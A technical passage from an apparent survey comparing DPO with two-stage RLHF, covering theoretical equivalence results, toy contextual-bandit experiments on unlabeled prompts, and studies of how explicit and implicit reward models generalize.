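Neither theorem requires many labels or good ones. With a small or skewed dataset, the two methods make the same mistakes. Swamy and colleagues don't discuss unlabeled prompts at this point, but the last step of the proof holds separately for each prompt, so $\hat\pi$ stays optimal whichever prompts the second stage uses.

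Swamy and colleagues assume a single best solution for simplicity and note that the argument otherwise applies to sets of solutions. This assumption matters if the networks are so flexible that what they do on cooking prompts places no constraint on what they do on tax prompts. Labels about cooking then leave the tax rewards undetermined, and infinitely many solutions fit equally well. Even though the sets of possible reward models and DPO policies match, training could pick a reward model and a DPO policy that disagree completely about tax. The theorems therefore rule out an advantage from the loss functions but not one from how networks generalize.

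Assuming exact optimization is also awkward, because the loss may have no minimum. With one label per pair, a flexible network can often fit every label, and the loss then keeps falling as the reward gaps grow.

### The log-linear case

A simpler model gives the same conclusion without requiring a unique solution. Let the reward and the policy use the same features $\psi(x,y)$ and the same weights $\theta$:

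$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\theta^\top\psi(x,y), \qquad \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,y)}}{Z_\theta(x)}.$$

The implicit reward of this policy is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\log Z_\theta(x).$$

As in the derivation of DPO, the last term cancels within each pair. The DPO loss and the reward-model loss are therefore the same function of $\theta$, and the same optimizer with the same starting point finds the same $\hat\theta$ for both. By the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the best policy for the reward $r_{\hat\theta}$ on any prompt is

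$$\frac{1}{Z_{\hat\theta}(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_{\hat\theta}(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_{\hat\theta}(y\mid x),$$

which is the policy DPO has already returned. Suppose the only feature is whether a response names a source, and the labels, all about cooking, give it a weight of 1. DPO then multiplies the odds of a sourced response by $e \approx 2.7$ on every prompt, including tax questions that nobody labeled. Training on those questions against the reward model would aim for exactly the same odds.

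*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two methods also need the same number of labels in this setting. Nika and colleagues had earlier found a difference when the policy needed more features than the reward, but here the policy and the reward use the same features.

Extra prompts can still help two-stage RLHF catch up with DPO. If the second stage has too few prompts, several policies may do equally well on them and behave differently elsewhere, and more prompts rule out the wrong ones. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) contains a bound from which one can estimate how much this matters. It concerns a variant of RLHF with an added entropy term, and it assumes that the preferences come from a target policy and that the policy class $\Pi$ contains the optimal policy for every reward in the class $\mathcal{R}$. With $n$ labeled prompts,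 the average KL divergence from the target to the learned policy is at most of order

$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + \frac{C_{\mathcal{R}}}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how sharply preferences reflect the target's probabilities, and $C_{\mathcal{R}}$ is larger when the labeled responses cover the target's responses poorly. The proof of the first term uses only the prompts, bounding the chance that two different policies agree on all $n$ of them. With $m$ prompts in the second stage, the $n$ in the first term should therefore become $m$, although *Beyond RLHF* doesn't state this. The second term depends on the labels and wouldn't change.

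The second term is also much larger. If the two classes are the same size, $C_{\mathcal{R}} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$, and log-probabilities stay within 1 of their average on each prompt, the constants from the proof make the label term roughly 800 times the prompt term. These worst-case constants are very loose, so the exact ratio means little, but the bound gives no reason to expect much from extra prompts.

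### A policy that cannot adapt to the prompt

All these equivalences require the explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward to be the same function, apart from a constant for each prompt. If they are, the DPO policy is already optimal for the reward model on every prompt, so extra prompts can't improve it. Extra prompts can help only if the two functions differ by more than this constant on prompts that users send. For example, the policy might be unable to express what the reward model has learned, or the two networks might generalize differently from the same labels.

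A small example shows the effect of a limited policy. Each user sends one of two prompts. Prompt A asks for a brief explanation, and prompt B, which makes up 90% of what users send, asks for a detailed one. Answer 1 is brief and answer 2 is detailed. The policy can't adjust to the requested length, so it must give answer 1 with the same probability $p$ on both prompts.

All the labels are for prompt A, where they show that answer 1 is better by 1. The reward model is linear with a single feature, equal to $+\tfrac12$ if the answer has the requested length and $-\tfrac12$ if it doesn't. The labels set the weight on this feature to 1. On prompt B, the reward model therefore correctly scores answer 1 lower by 1.

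With no KL penalty, a policy trained on A alone always picks answer 1. Compared with answer 2, this gains 1 on a tenth of use and loses 1 on the rest:

$$0.1\times 1 + 0.9\times(-1) = -0.8.$$

If the second stage trains on the prompts in the proportions that users send them, the reward model gives the same average of $-0.8$, and the policy switches to answer 2.

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy changes gradually, rather than abruptly, as the share $q$ of policy prompts that are B grows. If the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one half, the best policy has $p = \sigma\big((1-2q)/\beta\big)$. The table uses $\beta = 1$.

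| Training | Share of B among policy prompts | Probability of answer 1 | Reward lost compared with always giving answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Plain two-stage RLHF | 0% | 73% | 0.58 |
| RLHF with unlabeled prompts in users' proportions | 90% | 31% | 0.25 |

DPO and plain two-stage RLHF produce the same policy, so the improvement comes entirely from the new prompts. These add information only about how often B occurs, not about preferences, because the labels on A and the form of the reward model already determine its predictions for B.

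The number of unlabeled prompts matters if the developer also trains the policy on the labeled ones. With 1,000 labeled copies of A, users must supply more than 1,250 prompts before B is in the majority and the policy starts to favor answer 2. Replacing the labeled prompts, as InstructGPT did, avoids this delay.

The example also depends on the reward model being right about B. If users wanted brief answers to both prompts, switching from answer 1 to answer 2 would lower the true reward by 1 on average, and the unlabeled prompts would make the policy worse. If the reward model ignored the requested length, as the policy does, it would prefer answer 1 on both prompts, and adding B would change nothing. DPO's implicit reward has this flaw, so a DPO policy that labeled its own responses to B would label them incorrectly.

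Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give a general formula for such cases. When $\beta$ is large, so that the policy stays close to the reference, the RLHF solution is approximately

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\,F_\rho^{\dagger}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

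Here $\theta_0$ contains the reference policy's weights, $F_\rho^{\dagger}$ is the (pseudo)inverse of a matrix that measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its weights, and $\rho$ is the prompt distribution. Both the matrix and the expectation average over prompts, so changing the prompts can change the formula's result. In the two-prompt example, with $\rho$ set to the mix of policy prompts, the formula gives the exact log-odds, $(1-2q)/\beta$.

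For DPO, Gopalan and colleagues prove that training finds the implicit reward closest to the true one, weighting each comparison by how often it appears in the data. A prompt with no comparisons therefore has zero weight. If some policy's implicit reward equals the true reward, the weights don't matter and DPO agrees with RLHF. Otherwise, the weights affect the result even with unlimited labels. In one of their examples, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If the data contain only comparisons between the first and third, DPO with $\beta = 1$ lowers the average reward from 1 to about 0.85.

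A large language model can distinguish a request for a brief answer from a request for a detailed one, so the two-prompt example exaggerates how limited a policy is. But training only a small part of the network, or stopping after a few updates, may limit a policy in a similar but milder way.

### Misspecified rewards and policies

A model class is *misspecified* if it doesn't contain the function to be learned. Shi and colleagues work out which method performs better under each kind of misspecification, given unlimited labels and perfect optimization. They compare the methods by true reward minus the KL penalty.

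| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy class doesn't | RLHF at least as good | Either can win, but equal if the two classes match |

In one construction, a limited policy class hurts DPO. Two responses have a reward of 12. A third has a reward of 0, and its features are the average of the other two's. The policy can lower the probability of the bad response only by favoring one good response over the other. The comparisons in the DPO loss favor the two good responses equally, so DPO stays at the reference policy and gives the bad response a third of the time. RLHF with an accurate reward model favors one of the good responses as strongly as the policy class allows, which cuts the probability of the bad one to about 12%.

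Giving the same limited features to the reward model reverses the result. The reward model then learns a constant score, so RLHF doesn't move from the reference policy, while an unrestricted DPO policy finds the optimum. Unlabeled prompts wouldn't help RLHF here, because a reward model that can't separate the responses gives the policy nothing to learn from on any prompt.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions by training GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, on a dataset about harmless answers. They compared RLHF with *online DPO*, which applies the DPO loss to newly ranked responses from the current policy. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF a perfect reward model, but online DPO did better when they left the policy unrestricted and froze most of the reward model.

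Their theory gives both methods the same prompts, and the constructions use only one prompt, so RLHF's advantage there does not come from unlabeled prompts. But the two-prompt example also combines an accurate reward model with a limited policy, and there the mix of prompts matters. If the reward model is weaker than the policy, adding prompts only trains the policy on more of the reward model's mistakes.

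### Simple rewards and complicated policies

The two rewards can also disagree when the policy isn't limited. Swamy and colleagues propose that reward models learn more from the same labels because judging a response is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, and a good reward may be simpler than the policy that maximizes it. This could give the reward model an advantage even when both networks have the same architecture and can therefore represent equally many functions.

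Suppose reward-model training considers only a set $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}$ of simple rewards, whose optimal policies form a small subset of all policies. By Theorem 3.1, two-stage RLHF then returns the best-fitting policy in that subset if the network can represent the optimal policy of the best-fitting simple reward, and if the implicit reward of the best-fitting policy in the subset is itself simple. RLHF in effect searches only this subset, while DPO searches all policies and so needs more labels.

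The theorem doesn't establish that real rewards are simpler. Swamy and colleagues support that claim by testing whether online DPO loses its advantage when judging a summary is no easier than writing one. On ordinary summaries of Reddit posts, online DPO beat standard DPO by 10 to 12 points of win rate across a range of dataset sizes. On two-word summaries, which should be about as easy to write as to judge, the advantage was about one point at most. The advantage also vanished when they scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference, a reward that is hard to learn without knowing the references.

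Both results have other possible explanations. A policy that writes only two words can make few mistakes that the stored pairs don't already cover. In the overlap test, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help, because it had no access to the references it needed.

Shi and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for responses of just two tokens (the units of text that a language model writes). The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A policy's choice of that token also depends on how good the possible second tokens are, so it usually depends on all $d$ features. With $n$ labels, the squared error of the best sparse reward estimate shrinks like $k\log d/n$, while no estimator for the DPO policy can achieve a squared error below order $d/n$ once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$.

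The advantage is smaller than it sounds. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the features were enough for a good reward model. With 4,096 features, that puts $k\log d$ between 35% and 62% of $d$, so explicit reward learning would need perhaps half as many labels, ignoring constants. The faster rate also requires searching over subsets of features, which is usually impractical. For a practical alternative, they prove only a rate of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is worse than $d/n$ at the sample sizes where DPO's limit applies. But in their experiment, which used ordinary training and 1,000 to 9,000 labeled pairs, explicit reward models learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, especially when labels were scarce.

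Like the theorem of Swamy and colleagues, this result is about how well two-stage RLHF uses labels. Using them better gives a better reward model, but the second stage might be able to transfer all of that improvement to the policy using only the labeled prompts. Unlabeled prompts are useful if the labeled ones aren't enough to do this.

A maze that Swamy and colleagues use to illustrate a related point suggests when that might happen. Learning the reward only requires seeing that paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall beat all others. Learning the policy from comparisons requires evidence about which way to turn in every cell. If each starting cell is a prompt, comparisons from a few of them could teach the reward model the rule, but the policy might still have to practice from the other cells to learn the routes.

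Theorem 3.1 assumes that the second stage finds the optimal policy for every prompt, so it leaves out this need for practice. Swamy and colleagues therefore expect extra prompts not to change the advantage of RLHF. When they nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, the win rate barely changed.

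## Toy experiments where the true reward is known

A policy may need practice on new prompts even when the reward model has already learned the right rule. This is easiest to check in a problem small enough that researchers can write down the true reward and calculate the optimality gap. Li and colleagues built two such problems, one linear and one with neural networks. Both are *contextual bandits*, in which the policy sees a prompt (here, just numbers), picks one of a few responses and receives a reward.

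The experiments on both problems compare DPO, plain two-stage RLHF, and extended two-stage RLHF with up to ten times as many unlabeled prompts as labeled ones. The reference policy and the policy that generated the labeled pairs both pick every response with equal probability, and $\beta$ is 0.01 throughout. Each gap is an average over ten random seeds, leaving out the best and worst results. Because there are so few possible responses, the RLHF methods compute the average score over all of them exactly instead of sampling, so plain RLHF has no response-sampling error.

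### The linear task

A prompt is a number $x$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and there are four responses, numbered $k = 1$ to $4$. The true reward is

$$r^*(x,k) = k\cos(\pi x) + \frac{2}{k}\sin(\pi x),$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14… and not a policy. The reward model starts out with the two features, $k\cos(\pi x)$ and $\sin(\pi x)/k$. It only has to learn their weights, which are really 1 and 2, from 20 labeled comparisons.

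The formula makes response 4 best for prompts below about 0.35 and response 1 best above that. For scale, a policy that picks responses at random has an optimality gap of 1.20.

Li and colleagues ran this task in two versions. In the matched version, the policy is log-linear in the same two features as the reward. In the mismatched version, the sine and cosine are swapped in the policy's features, which become $k\sin(\pi x)$ and $\cos(\pi x)/k$. They expected RLHF to have a bigger advantage in the mismatched version, because a policy and a reward model with different features can agree on the labeled prompts and still extrapolate differently. Training on unlabeled prompts could then bring the policy into agreement with the reward model.

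With matched features, the gap was 0.0865 for DPO, 0.0688 for plain RLHF and 0.0652 for RLHF with 200 unlabeled prompts. Even DPO closed 93% of the distance between a random policy and the best one. With mismatched features, the gaps were 0.4871, 0.2828 and 0.2685, in the same order.

### The neural task

The second problem is much harder. A prompt is a list of 50 numbers, each between −1 and 1, and the policy chooses among ten responses. The true reward is a fixed neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The reward model and the policy are separate networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and both have to learn their own features from 50 labeled comparisons.

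DPO had a gap of 0.4353 and plain RLHF a gap of 0.3230. Adding 100 unlabeled prompts, twice the number of labeled ones, reduced the gap to 0.1967, and adding 500 reduced it to 0.1855.

### New responses and new prompts

The table splits the improvement over DPO into two steps. The extended method uses ten times as many unlabeled prompts as labeled ones in every row. The rewards in the linear and neural tasks have different scales, so only the percentages can be compared across tasks.

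| Task | DPO | Plain RLHF | Extended RLHF | Reduction from DPO to plain | Reduction from plain to extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, matched | 0.0865 | 0.0688 | 0.0652 | 0.0177 | 0.0036 |
| Linear, mismatched | 0.4871 | 0.2828 | 0.2685 | 0.2043 | 0.0143 |
| Neural | 0.4353 | 0.3230 | 0.1855 | 0.1123 | 0.1375 |

In both linear versions, adding new prompts closed only about 5% of the gap that plain RLHF had left. In the neural task, it closed 43% of the gap and accounted for slightly more than half of the total improvement over DPO.

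Comparing plain with extended RLHF is cleaner than comparing DPO with plain RLHF, because the prompts change while the reward model and policy objective stay the same. Moving from DPO to plain RLHF adds new responses, but it also adds a separate reward model and changes the loss, so the new responses may not account for all of the gain.

The small effect in the linear task makes sense because the policy has only two weights, and 20 prompts spread along a single line already cover most of the possible inputs. When the features were mismatched, the new prompts produced four times the absolute improvement, but the gap to be closed was also four times as large. The results for new prompts therefore only weakly support Li and colleagues' explanation of why mismatch should favor RLHF. Most of the benefit in the mismatched version came with the switch from DPO to plain RLHF.

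In the neural task, 50 prompts cover almost none of a 50-dimensional space, and the policy network has more than 7,000 weights. The network can learn to pick the top-scoring response on each of those prompts without learning a rule that works elsewhere. New prompts make such memorization harder. This seems to be the need for practice that theorems assuming exact optimization leave out.

Most of the benefit came from the first 100 unlabeled prompts, though. They supplied 92% of the reduction, and the next 400 lowered the gap by only another 0.011. The most likely reason is reward error. Fifty comparisons are too few for a reward model to learn much about how the best response varies across 50 dimensions. It may have learned mainly which responses are good on average, and a policy could learn that from a modest number of prompts.

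### The matched-feature puzzle

With shared features and exact optimization, all three methods should return the same policy, as the log-linear derivation showed. In the matched experiment, however, DPO did worse than plain RLHF, and new prompts helped slightly. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that extra data helps two-stage RLHF use the reward model's ability to generalize, but with shared features the reward model generalizes no better than a fully trained DPO policy.

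One possible cause is separable data, in which some setting of the weights fits every label and the loss has no minimum. The paper's results are evidence against this, because the reward models got only 60% to 80% of their training labels right, whereas a linear model fitted to separable data would get them all right. Bradley–Terry labels are noisy enough to explain this accuracy, because even the true reward would agree with only about 74% of them, as calculated from the reward formula.

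Unfinished optimization is more plausible. Li and colleagues solved the reward-model fit with CVXPY, a package for convex problems, which should give a nearly exact answer. But they trained the policies with AdaGrad, a gradient method that shortens each weight's steps as its past gradients add up. The optimal policy's weights are the reward's weights divided by $\beta$, so for the true reward with $\beta = 0.01$ they are 100 and 200. If the weights start at zero and the gradients don't grow, AdaGrad with the paper's step size of 0.1 moves a weight by at most $0.2\sqrt{T}$ in $T$ steps. Reaching 200 would take at least a million steps.

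Plain RLHF has the same distant target, but it can do well long before it gets there. With weights of 10 and 20, it would lose only about 0.003 in reward, because the policy already picks the best response almost every time. The ratio between the weights is what matters, which probably puts DPO at a disadvantage. When DPO's weights are around 10, its implicit rewards are only about a tenth of their final size, so its gradients have hardly changed since the start. AdaGrad moves two weights with steady gradients at the same speed, whatever the size of those gradients, so the weights would be about equal when the second should be twice the first.

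A policy with equal weights switches from response 4 to response 1 at a prompt of 0.42 instead of 0.35. This lowers the reward by about 0.025, close to the 0.018 gap by which DPO fell short of plain RLHF. The RLHF objective corrects the mistake sooner, because choosing the wrong response directly lowers the expected score. The mistake is visible only at prompts near the switching point, and 200 prompts include more of those than 20 do, which might be why new prompts helped at all.

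The convergence rates of Nika and colleagues also suggest that DPO optimizes more slowly than RLHF. For log-linear policies, they bound DPO's optimization error after $t$ steps of gradient descent by a term of order $\frac{1}{\beta}(1-\beta/n)^t$. For RLHF, the corresponding terms are $(1-1/n)^t + e^{-t}/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $n = 20$, getting below 0.01 takes about 18,400 steps for DPO and 90 for RLHF. These figures are only a rough guide because they ignore constants and assume different optimizers from the one in the experiment.

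This is all inference, because Li and colleagues don't report how many steps they ran. Chance could also explain part of the difference, especially the 0.0036 from new prompts, since each average covers only eight runs. The code is public, so a simple test would be to run DPO until its loss stops falling. If the three gaps were then equal, the matched version would be evidence about optimization speed, not generalization.

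Shi and colleagues found a similar departure from the theory in an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. RLHF and online DPO both had access to it, and the policy was unrestricted, so both methods should have the same optimum. RLHF still pulled ahead as the researchers multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 and 4. Multiplying the reward by 4 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by 4, so this result fits the idea that a small $\beta$ makes direct methods harder to optimize. The comparison is loose because they tested online DPO and replaced PPO with a more stable regression loss. They also gave both methods the same 10,000 prompts and never varied that number, so the experiment can't measure the value of unlabeled prompts.

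### From ten responses to a language model

The neural task shows that the mechanism can work, because changing the policy prompts substantially raised the true reward while the labels and reward model stayed the same.

The 43% is a poor guide to the size of the effect in language models. Li and colleagues trained both networks from scratch, while a language model starts RLHF with features from pretraining that already connect one prompt to another. These connections could make new prompts less useful than in the toy problem. But writing a long response is far more complicated than choosing from ten options, so a language model might need more training.

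The toy prompts also all come from one distribution. When Li and colleagues plotted the policies from the mismatched task, DPO stayed close to the best policy around the labeled prompts, and RLHF tended to do better in regions with no labeled prompts. Those regions lacked labeled prompts only by chance, so the experiments don't test unlabeled prompts about a subject the labels don't cover, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong.

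Choosing from only ten ordinary responses also limits reward hacking, because the policy can exploit the reward model only by picking one that the reward model overrates. A language model can generate far more responses, so it has far more opportunities for reward hacking.

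## Do explicit reward models generalize better than policies?

A DPO policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward, so scoring extra prompts with a separate reward model is worthwhile only if that model ranks the responses better than the implicit reward does. Several groups have tested whether it does by training both kinds of reward on the same labels and counting how often each gives the higher score to the response that the annotator preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

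### Three kinds of novelty

A test pair can be unfamiliar in three ways. Suppose again that all the labels are about cooking.

- *New prompts from the same source*: another cooking question, which nobody has labeled.
- *Prompts from a new domain*: a tax question.
- *New wording or style*: a cooking answer that makes a familiar point in different words, perhaps because a different model wrote it.

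A policy produces new wording whenever it writes fresh responses, even to labeled prompts. A reward model that handles new wording well therefore supports plain two-stage RLHF as much as it supports the version extended to unlabeled prompts. Only the other two kinds of novelty bear directly on unlabeled prompts. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) draws similar distinctions. The three kinds are hard to separate in practice because a new topic also brings new wording. An answer to a tax question, for example, contains words that no cooking answer does.

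*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested an explicit reward model that ranked English summaries of Reddit posts with 72.3% accuracy. Translating only the posts (the prompts) into French, Spanish and German lowered accuracy to 70.3%. Translating only the summaries (the responses) lowered it to 65.7%, and translating both lowered it to 64.4%.

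But accuracy also fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected when they scrambled the posts completely. The reward model was probably scoring summaries partly on qualities that don't depend on the post, such as fluency. A policy can learn to write fluently from the labeled prompts alone, so accuracy that comes from scoring such qualities doesn't make new prompts useful.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) have the cleanest design for separating the effects of new prompts from those of new responses, in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They trained reward models on 51,200 pairs of responses written by 17 language models, then built test sets with new prompts, responses from four new models, or both. They tested only explicit reward models, and nobody appears to have run the same tests on implicit rewards.

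### An early comparison from 2024

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison of explicit and implicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They started from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters and trained each on one of three preference datasets: Chatbot Arena (users' votes between two chatbots), HH-RLHF (human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness) and UltraFeedback (varied prompts with labels from GPT-4). They then tested every model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets, which included web-search answers and Reddit summaries. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three language models.

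| Training data | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 78.8% | 67.9% | 65.4% |

On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the two kinds of reward were tied overall. On the other datasets, the explicit model led by 1.0 to 4.9 points in all nine combinations of language model and training data. Both kinds of reward did at least 10 points worse on average on the other datasets, a drop much larger than the explicit model's lead.

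These other datasets mix all three kinds of novelty. They also change the labelers, which may explain some of the lost accuracy, since GPT-4 and human voters don't always agree on which response is better. Results for individual datasets are less uniform than the averages. With the smallest language model, Gemma-2B, the explicit reward did better in 11 of 15 comparisons, and when the training data came from Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward did slightly better on two other chat datasets.

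Lin and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to isolating the effect of new prompts. They trained Gemma-2B rewards on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with labels from the same group of people. The explicit reward did better on both news sources. This is some of the most direct evidence for the premise in a new domain, though it covers only one small model and one task. However, DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' news test, which used different models, so a more accurate reward may not guarantee a better policy.

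### Splitting the implicit reward into its parts

An explicit reward scores the whole response at once, while an implicit reward adds up a term for each token and subtracts the log-probability under the reference policy. To separate the effects of these two differences, Swamy and colleagues trained a third kind of reward, which adds up token log-probabilities but has no reference policy. They trained all three from the same fine-tuned summarizer on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries.

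The explicit reward predicted held-out labels best, followed by the token-wise reward and then the DPO reward. Swamy and colleagues then used each reward for *best-of-N*, sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. As N grew, GPT-4o's judgments of the chosen summaries came to put the three rewards in the same order. This tests new responses to prompts from the same source, since every prompt was still a Reddit post, although Swamy and colleagues describe best-of-N as a test outside the training distribution.

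Some of the gap on Reddit summaries could come from undertraining the implicit rewards. According to the appendix, the explicit reward had ten times the learning rate of the other two and half the batch size, so it also took twice as many steps in its single pass through the data. Swamy and colleagues chose the lower rate because it produced better DPO policies, rather than for ranking accuracy. Lin and colleagues tuned both kinds of reward for validation accuracy and found no overall difference on held-out pairs.

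### Why an implicit reward depends on exact words

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed explanation of the difference, starting from how the two networks compute a score.

A language model has two parts. Its backbone turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden representation* $h$. An *unembedding matrix* $U$, which has one row $U_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, then turns $h$ into probabilities for the next token, in proportion to $e^{\langle U_v, h\rangle}$, where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product. An explicit reward model replaces $U$ with a single list of weights $u$. Its reward is

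$$r_{\text{ex}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle,$$

where $h_{x,y}$ represents the prompt with the entire response. The implicit reward keeps $U$ and depends on the probability of each token in turn.

Now suppose the backbone stays fixed and training takes one gradient step on a labeled pair $(x, y_w, y_l)$. The explicit reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\eta g\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\rangle,$$

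where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking. The new response gains if its representation is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Pretrained representations tend to reflect meaning, so "certainly" can gain from a label that favors "yes".

The implicit reward behaves differently. In the simplest case, where every response is a single token, the step moves only two rows of $U$, those for $y_w$ and $y_l$. The reward gap between two responses $a$ and $b$ to the prompt $\bar x$ changes by

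$$\eta g \beta^2\,\langle h_{\bar x}, h_x\rangle\,\big(s(a) - s(b)\big),$$

where $s$ is 1 for the token $y_w$, −1 for $y_l$ and 0 for every other token. If neither $a$ nor $b$ appeared in training, the gap never changes. Both start with an implicit reward of zero, so they stay tied forever, and accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50%. Razin and colleagues prove this for any number of steps, provided that the learning rate is small enough and both models can fit the training labels. The explicit reward model, given enough training, ranks correctly every pair that the widest-margin linear separator of the training representations ranks correctly.

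The same formula gives a more encouraging result for new *prompts*. If $a$ and $b$ are the training responses $y_w$ and $y_l$, the gap at the new prompt grows whenever the two prompts have similar representations. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) proves a related bound on the implicit reward's error on new prompts. Razin and colleagues point out that this bound assumes the responses are the same in training and testing. So in the simplified theory, new prompts alone needn't be a problem for DPO.

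A small experiment by Razin and colleagues shows the same thing when all the weights are trained. They took statements that a model might agree or disagree with and wrote a few stock responses to them, labeling agreement as preferred. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward on 80 prompts and tested them on 40 others. With the stock responses, both were perfectly accurate on the new prompts. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit reward was still perfectly accurate, but the implicit reward's accuracy was only 1.9% on new prompts and 2.2% on the training prompts.

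That is far worse than guessing, so the implicit reward usually ranked the paraphrases in the wrong order. Tokens that fit the same place in a sentence compete for probability. Making "yes" more likely takes probability away from "certainly", and making "no" less likely can give some to "nope". The stock phrases exaggerate the problem, since ordinary preference data contains many ways of saying the same thing.

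### Chat, math and code

Razin and colleagues then used ordinary preference data and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both rewards on either 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 math pairs from RewardMATH. Some of the tests come from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Each accuracy below is an average over the six models and three random seeds, with 200 test pairs per dataset.

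| Training data | Test data | Main novelty | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | New prompts, same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Held-out chat, responses paraphrased | Wording | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | RewardBench math | Domain | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | RewardBench code | Domain | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Math | Held-out RewardMATH | New prompts, same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
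| Math | RewardBench math | Wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | UltraFeedback chat | Domain | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Math | RewardBench code | Domain | 60.4% | 74.0% |

On new chat prompts from the same source, the explicit reward model led by almost 11 points. Razin and colleagues also attribute this gap to wording, since the held-out responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. If they are right, new prompts matter mainly because they introduce new wording.

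Lin and colleagues found a much smaller lead on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, less than 2 points on average. The difference may come from the amount of data, since they trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback samples, about fifty times as many as Razin and colleagues. With more labels, fewer of the words in the test pairs are missing from the training data. Shi and colleagues had also found that explicit reward models helped most when labels were scarce. The training procedures differed too. Razin and colleagues made five passes over the data, until both rewards fitted more than 99% of the training labels, and the implicit reward may suffer more from this overfitting. But the pattern held when they tried other learning rates and values of $\beta$ with one of the six models.

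The result reverses on new domains. After training on chat, the implicit reward averaged 72.0% on the math and code tests, against 62.1% for the explicit one. This weakens the case for unlabeled prompts, which seemed most valuable for subjects that the labels miss. The evidence that explicit reward models generalize better is strongest on prompts that resemble the labeled ones.

These results are not enough to conclude that implicit rewards are better at unfamiliar subjects. After training on chat, the implicit reward was far ahead of the explicit one on RewardBench math but only tied with it on RewardMATH, which covers the same subject. The implicit reward also did much better on RewardBench math after training on chat (73.7%) than after training on math (51.5%). This suggests that it was responding to some surface feature of the benchmark's solutions that happened to correlate with correctness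 after chat training. Razin and colleagues leave the cause open.

Lin and colleagues also got the opposite result on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which consist of math and code, when they changed the training data. After training on UltraFeedback, their explicit Gemma-2B reward scored 83.0% and the implicit one 71.7%. After training on Chatbot Arena, the explicit reward scored 62.0% and the implicit one 73.6%. Which reward does better in a new domain seems to depend heavily on the training data, so neither has a reliable advantage there.

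### Is the cause that writing is harder than judging?

Swamy and colleagues attribute the explicit reward's lead to the idea behind their Theorem 3.1, that judging a response is simpler than writing one. An implicit reward comes from a policy, so on this view training one means learning the harder task. They also found that, for best-of-N on summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. One would expect this result if judging summaries is easy.

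Razin and colleagues reject this as an explanation of ranking accuracy. They argue that an implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has *changed*, and a tiny probability can change by a large factor and remain tiny. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if the policy's total probability of answering correctly is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference policy's. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in a billion attempts and $\delta = \beta$. The trained policy might then solve it fewer than three times in a billion, even though its implicit reward ranks every correct response above every incorrect one.

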